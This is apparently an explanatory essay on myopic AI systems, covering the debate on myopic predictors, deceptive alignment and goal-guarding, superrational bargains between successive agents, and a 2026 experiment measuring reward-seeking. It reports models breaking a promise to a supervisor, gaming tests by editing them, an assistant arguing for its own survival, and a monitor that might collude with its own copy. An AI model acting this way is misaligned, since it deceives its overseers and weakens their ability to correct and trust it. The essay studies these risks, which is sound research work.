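Yudkowsky's doubt about myopic systems applies directly to Harold. Under the 2021 post that Hubinger wrote as evhub, a commenter called TekhneMakre restated it as a kind of conservation law: if an AI's plans succeed in bringing about specific, distant consequences, the AI must have reasoned about distant consequences. Building the AI out of myopic parts makes no difference, because together the parts would form a reasoner that is not myopic. Yudkowsky endorsed this wording.

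Another participant gave a reason to believe the law. Suppose one of the two roads to a store may be closed. To be sure of reaching the store, you have to choose your route based on which road is closed. A complicated plan may meet hundreds of such obstacles, and whatever carries it out reliably must respond to each of them.

Harold's case is consistent with the law. The reasoning about contracts and penalties happens in the computations that predict his emails, and the log carries its results forward to later predictions. The law doesn't require whatever does this reasoning to have a stake in the outcome. Hubinger accepted it, but said that he was proposing a single optimizer rather than an assembly of myopic parts.

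John Wentworth, another participant, separated two claims in Yudkowsky's position, that any task important enough to matter here requires long-range planning and that a myopic solver cannot do such a task. Hubinger agreed with the first but rejected the second, because a myopic solver could output whatever a far-sighted process would. Wentworth expected Yudkowsky to answer that the process being imitated would still be far-sighted, and so would be either dangerous or, more realistically, not capable enough.

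The danger does move in this way, because the owners are no safer from Harold when the model chooses its outputs without regard to their effects on the warehouse. A participant called dxu, trying to speak for Yudkowsky, added that deception comes from the same kind of reasoning as any other useful strategy, so no simple filter could remove deception and leave the other strategies. Hubinger replied that he wanted to imitate a process that was not deceptive to begin with, rather than filter a deceptive one.

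Edouard Harris illustrated the proposal with Bob, a clever man whom everyone trusts. If developers could train a model to act as Bob would and run it a million times faster, it might solve problems that Bob could not solve in his lifetime. Yudkowsky answered that someone would build a dangerous AI by easier means many years before anyone could make a good enough copy, and that imperfect copies would kill people if developers used them for vast amounts of work. A copy that departed from Bob's judgment once in 10,000 decisions would do so 100 times in a million. Other copies might catch random mistakes, but checking would help much less if every copy made the same mistake.

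### Choosing whom to simulate

Hubinger and colleagues assume that developers have obtained a myopic predictor, meaning one that does not choose its outputs for their effects. It would never turn the world into a supercomputer for making predictions, unless it was predicting an agent that would. They propose using such a model to predict people doing valuable work, such as research on AI safety. They consider it highly unsafe to ask the model to predict itself or another AI system, because the predicted system may be unsafe.

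A prompt establishes only that certain words appeared, and the model infers what circumstances would most likely have produced them, so developers can't settle who is writing just by naming an author. When Hubinger and colleagues gave a version of GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that there was no single solution. When they added "ARC Technical Report", which refers to an alignment research group, it wrote that the report presented a full solution.

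Both results were first attempts, from a model also trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, so they show little about how reliable the method is. They do illustrate a difficulty, because the second prompt produced a document that claimed to solve the problem, which is not the same as the model's best attempt at solving it.

Asking for better work also makes it more likely that the predicted author is an AI. Suppose that people wrote 999,000 of a million research reports and AI systems wrote the other 1,000. If one in 100,000 human reports and one in 100 AI reports contain a breakthrough, there are about ten breakthroughs of each kind. A model continuing a breakthrough report should then give roughly even odds that an AI wrote it. If some of those AI systems had hidden aims, the model could produce text that served those aims even if it didn't share them.

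Changing the date in the prompt does not clearly help. A report dated 2050 may come from a world full of powerful AI systems, some of them malign. A report dated to the present avoids that problem, but a sudden breakthrough today is so unlikely that the model may infer something strange, such as an AI that has deceived everyone. Hubinger and colleagues do not favor either date.

It is also unclear whether models would treat a future date as real. When the team asked another version of GPT-3.5 to judge newspaper articles, it often rejected those dated after 2022, even when it had accepted the same articles with earlier dates. Its judgments were erratic: it might reject an article dated 2050 and accept it again with the date 2100, and it accepted a report of snow in New York in July.

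One suggested remedy is to label every training document with its true date and web address, so that developers can later specify a reliable source. They could also add more observations to the prompt, such as reviews by trusted researchers or evidence that the document was not posted on April 1. This should help to exclude jokes and fiction, but it would be less effective at excluding text by a capable AI, which might have persuaded the reviewers too.

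The same care applies when a model reasons in writing before it answers. At each step, the model predicts what some reasoner would write next, so developers have to trust that reasoner throughout. A prompt that begins with a careful scientist may, after several pages, look more like the work of a different kind of author.

### When a model continues its own text

In a long rollout, most of the text in the model's context really is AI-written. According to the 2023 essay on the three kinds of myopia, larger models often come to treat such text as a language model's output, because it drifts away from what people write. The evidence for this was anecdotal. One reader was skeptical and asked for examples. Another had seen the same thing in a large model but was not allowed to share its outputs. That reader also said that many users of pretrained models had noticed it and that a research group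 was trying to measure it.

There is reason to doubt that it happens automatically. Suppose a model's predictions combine two hypotheses, that a person wrote the text and that a machine did, and the model initially gives the machine a probability of 1 in 10,000. If the software draws each token at exactly the model's probabilities, that figure cannot rise on average, because the predictions already allow for both kinds of author. Rollouts that raise the figure are balanced by others that lower it.

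However, developers often change the probabilities before drawing a token, to favor the more likely ones, and real models do not combine hypotheses perfectly. If each token therefore adds an average of 0.01 to the log-odds that a machine is writing, the odds grow by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, after 1,000 tokens. The probability of a machine author would then typically be about 69 per cent.

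A model that attributed the text to another AI could predict that AI as it would predict anyone else. If it attributed the text to itself, it would be predicting something that depended on its own answer. The software would write "yes" with whatever probability the model gave it, so every probability would be a fixed point.

The 2023 essay concludes that predictions of this kind are fundamentally not consequence-blind. That seems too strong, because the model might keep writing as though a person were the author, without choosing anything for its effects. But something other than accuracy has to determine what it writes, and one candidate is how AI is described in its training text. If many stories in that text have AI systems turning against their makers, the model may be more likely to write such a turn once it infers that an AI is the author. The resulting scheming character would correctly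 identify itself as the model, so it could make plans based on its real situation, unlike Harold, who wrongly believes he is a warehouse manager.

### Assistants trained by reinforcement learning

Simulator theory was about models that had only learned to predict text. In 2023, Murray Shanahan and two colleagues applied a similar idea to chatbots, describing their apparent beliefs and wishes as role play. They argued that a chatbot playing a character that wants to survive can still do real damage if it has tools. Anthropic's persona selection model, published in 2026, extends the idea to finished assistants. On this account, a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant.

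Part of this has a mathematical basis. Developers often combine the reward with a penalty for moving away from the probabilities the model gave before, and Hubinger and colleagues count this among the ways to condition a predictor. If π₀(y) is the earlier probability of an answer y, R(y) is its reward and β is the weight of the penalty, the best policy is

π(y) = π₀(y) e^(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training that reached this optimum would reweight the answers the model could already give.

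Suppose a pretrained model continues requests for advice as a frank adviser 60 per cent of the time, an evasive one 30 per cent and a flatterer 10 per cent. Raters give the frank adviser's answers a reward of 1, the evasive adviser's 0 and the flatterer's 2. With β at 0.5, the best policy speaks as the flatterer 54 per cent of the time, the frank adviser 43 per cent and the evasive one 3 per cent. With β at 0.1, it speaks as the flatterer more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

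No new character appears in this example, so the persona account fits it well. But training favors the flatterer because of how his answers affect the raters, which is the incentive to steer that reinforcement learning creates. When one character accounts for nearly everything a model writes, the model's aims and the character's differ little in practice. The 2022 essay makes a related point, that reinforcement learning tends to produce systems in which the trained model and the agent it acts as are the same.

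The formula describes the best possible result, which real training may not reach. If the penalty is weak and training is long, a model may also learn strategies that are extremely rare in human text, which makes it less natural to say that training has selected an existing character. Hubinger and colleagues were unsure whether models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback are best understood as predictors, and developers have relied on reinforcement learning much more since then.

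Existing experiments do not show which account is correct. The model acting as a help-desk assistant learned from example answers to argue for its own survival. It may have inferred from those answers what sort of character was speaking, or it may have acquired an aim that would appear whatever character it played.

Researchers could look for the difference by having an assistant write endings to two sets of stories. In one set, an AI character wants to stay on, and in the other, it wants its owners to switch it off. If the tendency to favor survival belongs only to the assistant character, the endings should depend on what each story's character wants and on how such stories usually go. If the model itself favors survival, the endings in both sets should leave the AI running more often than those two factors would explain.

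Such a tilt could come from either the model itself or the assistant character, which may be the author of the stories and may prefer those endings. To find out which, the researchers would have to repeat the test with documents that give no sign of an assistant, such as the middle chapters of a novel. If the tilt disappeared, it probably came from the assistant character. If it remained, they would still have to rule out that the assistant's habits had spread to everything the model writes.

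## How a short-sighted model can still act for the future

A model trained only on short-term results could still act for later ones, for two reasons. It might care about later results, because a myopic objective limits what training rewards without limiting what the model aims at. Or it might care only about the present step and still act in ways that benefit later steps, because of how it reasons about its own choices.

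### Deceptive alignment

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) introduced the term "deceptive alignment" for a model that behaves well in training to protect its own aims. Its example is a robot on a small grid. Training rewards the robot for going to corner A, but the robot's own goal is to reach corner B in as many runs as possible. The robot has two training runs, then three runs after release. If it goes to B during training, training changes its goal to A, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training runs, it keeps its goal and can reach B in all three runs after release.

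Suppose the robot gives each run γ times the weight of the one before. Going to B at once is worth 1, and waiting until after release is worth γ² + γ³ + γ⁴. Waiting is better only if γ is above about 0.68. A robot with a γ of 0 goes straight to B, and its developers find out that it has the wrong goal.

According to the paper, deceptive alignment has three conditions. First, the model's goal must extend beyond the next parameter update. Second, the model must know that training is selecting it for some objective, and roughly what that objective is. Third, it must expect the threat of modification to end, either because training stops or because of something the model does. A value-myopic model does not meet the first condition. A consequence-blind model could know everything the other two require, but it would not choose its outputs to protect a goal.

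*Scheming AIs* (2023) calls this the classic goal-guarding story and examines what else it requires. Pretending must preserve the model's goals, and those goals must have a good enough chance of gaining power later to justify the pretense. The grid example assumes both. If each training run had a 50% chance of changing the robot's goal even when it went to A, the goal would survive both runs only a quarter of the time. By waiting, the robot would then reach B only 0.75 times on average, so it would do better to go there at once.

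If the conditions hold, training may sustain the deception. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that high reward makes supervisors more likely to trust a model and release copies of it, and makes gradient descent less likely to change the model's goals much. The model behaves well because of its hidden goal, so rewarding the good behavior would also reinforce the goal.

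### Where longer aims could come from

One proposed explanation for long-term goals is that training favors simple models. The goal "make paperclips" is shorter than "make paperclips until the end of this episode", and a model with the shorter goal could still do well in training by working out what training rewards and doing it. Hubinger and colleagues describe a scenario in which the intended goal is so complex that training produces a model with a simple long-term goal instead.

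In another of their scenarios, the model starts with a goal that only roughly matches the training objective, then comes to understand the objective more accurately than its goal reflects it. On the grid, a robot with goal B and a γ of 0 does badly in training. Changing its goal to A would fix this, but so would raising γ above 0.68, because the robot would then go to A to protect its goal. Training that scored every run separately could therefore produce a robot that plans across runs. But in this example, raising γ makes no difference until it reaches 0.68, so gradient descent would have no slope to follow.

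A model might also develop longer-term aims from the structures it uses to predict people. People plan ahead, so predicting them well requires some way to work out what a planner would do. Hubinger and colleagues think gradient descent could repurpose these structures so that the model itself plans, particularly during reinforcement learning. Suppose developers reward a pretrained model for being helpful. At first it predicts what a very helpful agent would write. But it no longer has to predict anyone else, so training could remove everything except that agent's planning. Mixing ordinary pretraining into the reinforcement learning might prevent this, since the model would still have to predict all kinds of text.

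Selecting among whole models, as in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues, could also favor longer-term aims, even if each training run rewarded only short-term results.

Researchers had little direct evidence for any of these routes when *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) appeared. They had examples of goal misgeneralization, in which a model learns a goal that fits the training rewards but is not the one its developers intended. One agent, trained on game levels where a coin always lay at the right-hand end, learned to run to that end rather than to collect the coin. But researchers had not seen goal misgeneralization produce a long-term goal, and the paper described this step as the most uncertain on the path to deceptive alignment.

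### Why prediction may be less prone to deception

Hubinger and colleagues think the case for deceptive alignment is substantially weaker for predictive models. A deceptive model and an honest one both need detailed knowledge of the world to get a low loss, so the comparison depends on how much more it takes to specify each one's goal. "Satisfy human preferences" takes a lot to specify, because the model needs some rule for working out what people prefer. A simple long-term goal could easily be shorter. But given enough knowledge of the world, "predict the next token" is also very short, so a deceptive model would not have much of an advantage.

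A predictor also needs a rule for how the world turns into its data, which Hubinger and colleagues call the model's "camera". For a language model, it might be "whatever appears on these websites from 2015 to 2022". A deceptive model does not have to store this rule, because it can work out which answer would bring it the most power. But it does need a camera for its own goal, such as a way to count paperclips. The comparison between the two models may therefore depend on which camera is simpler, and developers could simplify the predictor's camera by collecting their data in a straightforward way.

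Pretraining also does little to reward a model for learning about its own situation, which it would have to understand to deceive anyone. This protection would not last, because such knowledge eventually helps to predict some text, including papers about AI. Even then, pretraining would not directly reward having a long-term goal.

Developers might want to ask a predictor about imaginary worlds, where they cannot check the answers, and this would make deception easier. Hubinger and colleagues find it plausible that training predictors does not lead to deceptive alignment, but they would like to confirm this by examining the models' internal workings. Their main argument depends on the relative complexity of goals inside a trained network, which nobody has measured.

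### A bargain with earlier agents

A model that values only the present step may still act as if it valued later ones. *Open Problems with Myopia* illustrates this with a button that gives an agent 1 point in the current episode and takes away 10 in the next. We can treat the agent in each episode as a separate agent that cares only about its own points. The current agent can't change what the previous one did, and pressing adds 1 point, so pressing seems the obvious choice.

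If all the agents press, however, each gets 1 − 10 = −9, whereas each gets 0 if they all refrain. An agent would therefore agree to refrain if and only if the previous agent had refrained, because it would give up 1 point to avoid losing 10, a net gain of 9.

The agents cannot meet to make this agreement, but they may not need to, because they reason in nearly the same way and know it. *Superrationality* is the idea that agents in this position should expect to make the same choice, so each should choose what would be best if all of them chose it. An agent that is about to press can be fairly sure that the previous agent pressed too.

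The match does not have to be close. Let d be the probability that the previous agent pressed if this one presses, minus the probability that it pressed if this one refrains. Refraining is then better by

10d − 1

points, so the agent should refrain if d is more than 0.1. The agent in the very first episode has no predecessor and simply loses a point by refraining. But if the agents' choices always match, an agent that does not know its episode should still refrain unless it is at least 90 per cent sure that it is the first.

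Whether an agent accepts this reasoning depends on its decision theory. An agent using causal decision theory counts only what its choice would cause. Pressing cannot cause an earlier agent to have pressed, so it presses. An agent using evidential decision theory also counts what its choice would be evidence of, which here includes the previous agent's choice, so it refrains. An agent using functional decision theory also refrains, because it chooses as though it were setting the output of the procedure that all the agents follow.

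Refraining represents deception here. The essay suggests two things that a deceptive model might gain from such a bargain. One is its continued existence, because gradient descent might change it greatly if it failed to deceive. The other is release, which may be unlikely for any particular version of the model but would be very valuable to it.

### Not knowing one's place

An agent can reach a similar result by ordinary causal reasoning if it does not know where it is in the sequence. Suppose that pressing the button still earns 1 point but now takes 10 points from every agent after step 1,000, including the one that pressed if it is among them. If q is the agent's probability of being past step 1,000, pressing is worth

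1 − 10q

points to it, so it should refrain if q is above 10 per cent. If it considers every step in the run equally likely, it should press in a run of 1,100 steps, where q is about 9 per cent, and refrain in a run of 1,200, where q is about 17 per cent. It refrains only to protect its own present reward, but this also spares the later agents.

The essay's other example is a prisoner's dilemma between Alice and Bob, who each care only about their own reward. Each can cooperate or defect. In every cell, Alice's reward comes first and Bob's second:

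| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Alice defects | 2, −1 | −1, −1 |

Alice gets more by defecting if Bob cooperates, and gets −1 either way if he defects. So she never does worse by defecting than by cooperating, and the same is true for Bob.

Now suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that their actions will be swapped, so that Alice does what Bob chose and Bob does what Alice chose. If Alice chooses to cooperate and Bob to defect, each gets −1 half the time and 2 the other half, for an average of 0.5. The average rewards are:

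| | Bob chooses to cooperate | Bob chooses to defect |
|---|---|---|
| Alice chooses to cooperate | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Alice chooses to defect | 0.5, 0.5 | −1, −1 |

Cooperation is now strictly dominant, meaning that it gives each player a higher average payoff than defecting, whatever the other chooses. This is true whenever the chance of a swap, s, is above one-third, so a 50 per cent chance is not required. Against a cooperator, defecting earns 2 − 3s on average, while cooperating earns 1.

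The essay compares this to John Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose the rules of a society without knowing what position they will have in it. Even selfish people then have a reason to look after everyone. Similarly, a model that cannot tell whether it is in training or has been released might deceive because the possible benefit outweighs the downside.

Hubinger and colleagues mention that a predictor might reason this way when developers feed its answers back into it. Suppose it answers two questions in a row. Distorting either answer adds 0.05 to the error on that answer, but distorting the first also lowers the error on the second by 0.3. A predictor that optimizes only its present accuracy will not distort an answer that it knows to be the first. But if it cannot tell which question it is answering and expects to act the same way on both, distortion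 adds 0.05 to its present error and half the time lowers that error by 0.3, for an average reduction of 0.1. Causal reasoning alone would not lead it to distort its answers, because distorting the second answer cannot change the first. The predictor must also treat its two choices as linked.

### Counterfactual mugging

In a *counterfactual mugging*, an agent accepts a loss because of what would have happened if it were the kind of agent that refused. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a version with two buttons. STOP ends the sequence and gives the present agent 1 point. DEFERENCE takes 1 point from the present agent and gives the previous agent 10.

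An agent that values existing might press DEFERENCE even though it already exists and would get 2 more points by pressing STOP. The previous agent may have decided whether to let it exist by predicting which button it would press. If so, only agents that would press DEFERENCE are likely to exist.

A causal agent presses STOP because its choice cannot affect whether it came into existence. An agent using updateless decision theory may defer, because it follows the policy that would have looked best before it learned anything about its situation, including that it exists. According to the essay, functional decision theory leads to the same result. In the case of deception, a released model might keep serving the goals of its earlier versions because it believes it would not otherwise exist.

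### Whether consequence-blindness survives

All these arguments show how a model with value myopia can still act for the future. The examples of uncertainty about position and swapped actions do not show this for a consequence-blind model, because the agents in them choose actions for their effects on reward. A model that ignored those effects would have no reason to refrain or cooperate.

The superrational bargain and counterfactual mugging are harder to classify. In both, an agent acts because of what its choice implies about an earlier agent, even though the choice does not affect that agent's decision. If consequence-blindness means ignoring only what an output causes, it does not rule out this kind of reasoning.

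Hubinger and colleagues take the term "consequence-blindness" from earlier work by Hudson and others, but call it somewhat nebulous because a prediction can do more than change what its readers do. It can also affect which questions people ask next, and other AI systems can anticipate it. Even if developers tried to avoid these effects by asking only about the past, a model could still reason that similar models would make similar predictions, and choose one that would be self-fulfilling for all of them.

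To rule out these cases, the definition would have to cover what an output implies about other systems' choices as well as what it causes. A model that calculated and reported the probability of each token could meet this stricter definition. It would have no reason to accept a bargain, because it would not compare possible outputs by their rewards, whereas a model that chose outputs to minimize its own loss might accept one.

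### A deliberately limited decision theory

Xu and Hubinger's proposed remedy is to build agents that cannot reason in these ways. They call it "dumb decision theory". An agent that followed it would:

- always defect against copies of itself, and take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor has filled one box only if it expected the agent to leave the other;
- try to cheat on any bargain based on similar reasoning, and be unable to commit itself in advance;
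- never be uncertain about which agent it is;
- refuse counterfactual muggings;
- never turn itself into an agent with a different decision theory, or build one.

Causal decision theory meets the requirements about copies, bargains and muggings, and may meet the one about uncertainty. It fails the last requirement, because a causal agent can sometimes see that it would do better by following another theory.

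Parfit's hitchhiker, a standard problem, shows why. A driver finds someone stranded in the desert and will take her to town only if she will pay $100 on arrival. The driver can tell whether she will. Suppose the rescue is worth $1,000 to her. A causal agent has no reason to pay once she reaches town, so the driver leaves her behind and she gets nothing. An agent that keeps its promises gains $900. A causal agent still in the desert would therefore turn herself into an agent that keeps its promises if she could.

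This objection is strongest against agents that care about the future. An agent that cared only about the present step would have no reason to make the change, because the benefit comes later. But developers who could guarantee such strict value myopia would already have solved much of the original problem.

One reader of the essay disliked the idea of relying on AI systems to stay dumb in a few respects while becoming more capable than people in others. The reader also thought that making agents follow this theory would be about as hard as aligning them, and that it wouldn't be enough for an agent to be sure who it was, since it could be sure that it was in a simulation. The reply was that the theory might describe a different sort of agent, one that would see others making these bargains as giving up reward for nothing.

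LCDT is a more precise attempt at a limited decision theory. An LCDT agent predicts other agents' choices from a fixed prior, so it expects the same loss from the previous episode whatever it does, and it would therefore press the button. But Hubinger and colleagues think it is extremely difficult to control which decision theory a predictor learns, and they are not sure that decision theory is the right way to describe a predictor.

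Ordinary training may help keep agents short-sighted. A policy gradient that counted only the present reward would make the button agent more likely to press, since pressing always adds 1 point to that reward. Another reader of the essay expected such training to teach reward-seeking agents to reject superrational bargains and counterfactual muggings, as long as it included suitable examples. Selection among whole models might instead teach them to accept these deals. The reader was less hopeful about preventing agents from changing their own decision theory, and about agents that suspect they are in a simulation.

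### How far ahead reward-seekers look

A *reward-seeker* is a model that tries to do whatever it believes will be rewarded. Whether it would respond to distant incentives depends on which reward it cares about. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, distinguishes several possibilities. A model might care only about the reward that training credits to its present action, or about reward over the whole episode, meaning all the actions that share a reward with the present one. It might instead want to influence how the released model behaves, even if this means giving up reward. A *schemer* wants that influence for the sake of some later goal.

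Even a model that cares about only one episode may look far ahead if it believes the episode is long. If it regarded its entire use after release as a single episode, it could have reason to plan months ahead. It might also respond to the promise of a later reward. Redwood Research imagines a model that monitors a copy of itself, where the copy offers to reward the monitor after taking control. The monitor might be too myopic to care about a reward that comes so late.

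Redwood Research agrees that, in theory, reinforcement learning selects for causal agents, which would not return a favor they had already received. But an agent with full control of its reward system could return favors while giving up almost nothing, so even a slight inclination to do so might be enough for agents to cooperate.

Short-term goals may also be unstable. If a model has a strong goal of getting reward now and a weak long-term goal, Redwood Research thinks the long-term goal is somewhat likely to prevail as the model reflects on its goals. A goal of getting reward now gives a model little reason to make sure it still has that goal tomorrow. These arguments concern idealized models, and Redwood Research expects real ones to have mixed motives.

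### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Experiments have begun to measure reward-seeking in real models. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research tested whether models change their behavior when they come to believe that the grader rewards something different. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs.

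The researchers fine-tuned the model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, that described the grader's preferences. They did not state these preferences to the model directly, because a capable model might disbelieve such a statement or recognize a test. The documents did not describe AI models acting on the preferences, since the model could then have learned to imitate that behavior.

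A change in behavior would still have been ambiguous. If a model learned that the grader liked a certain coding style and began to use it, the model might have assumed that users liked it too. The documents therefore gave another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, the opposite preference. The researchers trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If R is how often a copy shows the feature f, their measure was

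R(grader wants f, other party does not) − R(other party wants f, grader does not)

A positive gap means that the model tends to side with the grader.

They applied this to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. On neutral choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, the average gap in the grader's favor grew over the run, while the gaps between other parties changed comparatively little. The increase in the grader's favor was clear on two of the four main sets of coding tasks and mixed on the other two.

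The most striking result involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then could finish its task only by using it. The documents stated either that the grader rewarded finishing tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse. The models broke the promise at these rates:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
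|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The gap rose from 16 percentage points to 78. With either set of documents, the early checkpoint broke far fewer promises than before, perhaps because both sets drew attention to honesty. The gap is therefore more informative than either rate alone. A second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify reports, showed a similar pattern.

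Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. On one choice of coding style, the average gap in the grader's favor was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and 86 for the version trained to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the gap rose from 2 points to 15.

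To check the method, the researchers trained three models to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right party, but on three of four sets of tasks, the model trained to please users still slightly favored the grader. The researchers also had to adjust the documents and fine-tuning extensively to get reliable results, so a new model that shows no gap could still be a reward-seeker. The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run.

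The study does not distinguish a model that wants the grader's approval as an end from one that wants it as a means to something else. Only the second could be deceptively aligned. Future tests could separate the two by changing what a model believes approval will lead to. If a model learned that the grader could no longer modify it or affect its release, it should lose interest in approval it wanted only for protection. The results also do not show that the models cared about anything beyond the current episode, since a value-myopic reward-seeker would break the promise too.

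These results are stronger evidence against consequence-blindness in these models, because the late checkpoint's choices depended heavily on which choice it expected to earn a reward. Imitation could still explain them, since even without examples of reward-seeking in the documents, a model may have learned from other text that AI systems do what their graders reward.

### What this says about pure predictors

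Højmark and colleagues did not test a model that had only learned to predict text. Even the early o3 checkpoint had gone through some reinforcement learning. The gap grew over the run, which fits the view that reinforcement learning, and not pretraining, makes models seek reward, but the study did not measure the gap before the run began.

The results bear on how further training may change a predictor. Hubinger and colleagues warned that reinforcement learning could turn a model's ability to predict planners into planning of its own. That would explain a growing sensitivity to the grader, but so would training that made the model more likely to speak as a character who tries to please graders.

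Researchers could apply the same method to a pretrained model before any reinforcement learning. They would give it the two sets of documents and have it continue records of programmers at work, with no sign that an AI had written the code. An accurate predictor should follow the grader no more often than such programmers would. If the model followed the grader much more often, pretraining might have produced some reward-seeking. If it did so only when the record said that an AI was writing, it might just be predicting how AI systems behave.
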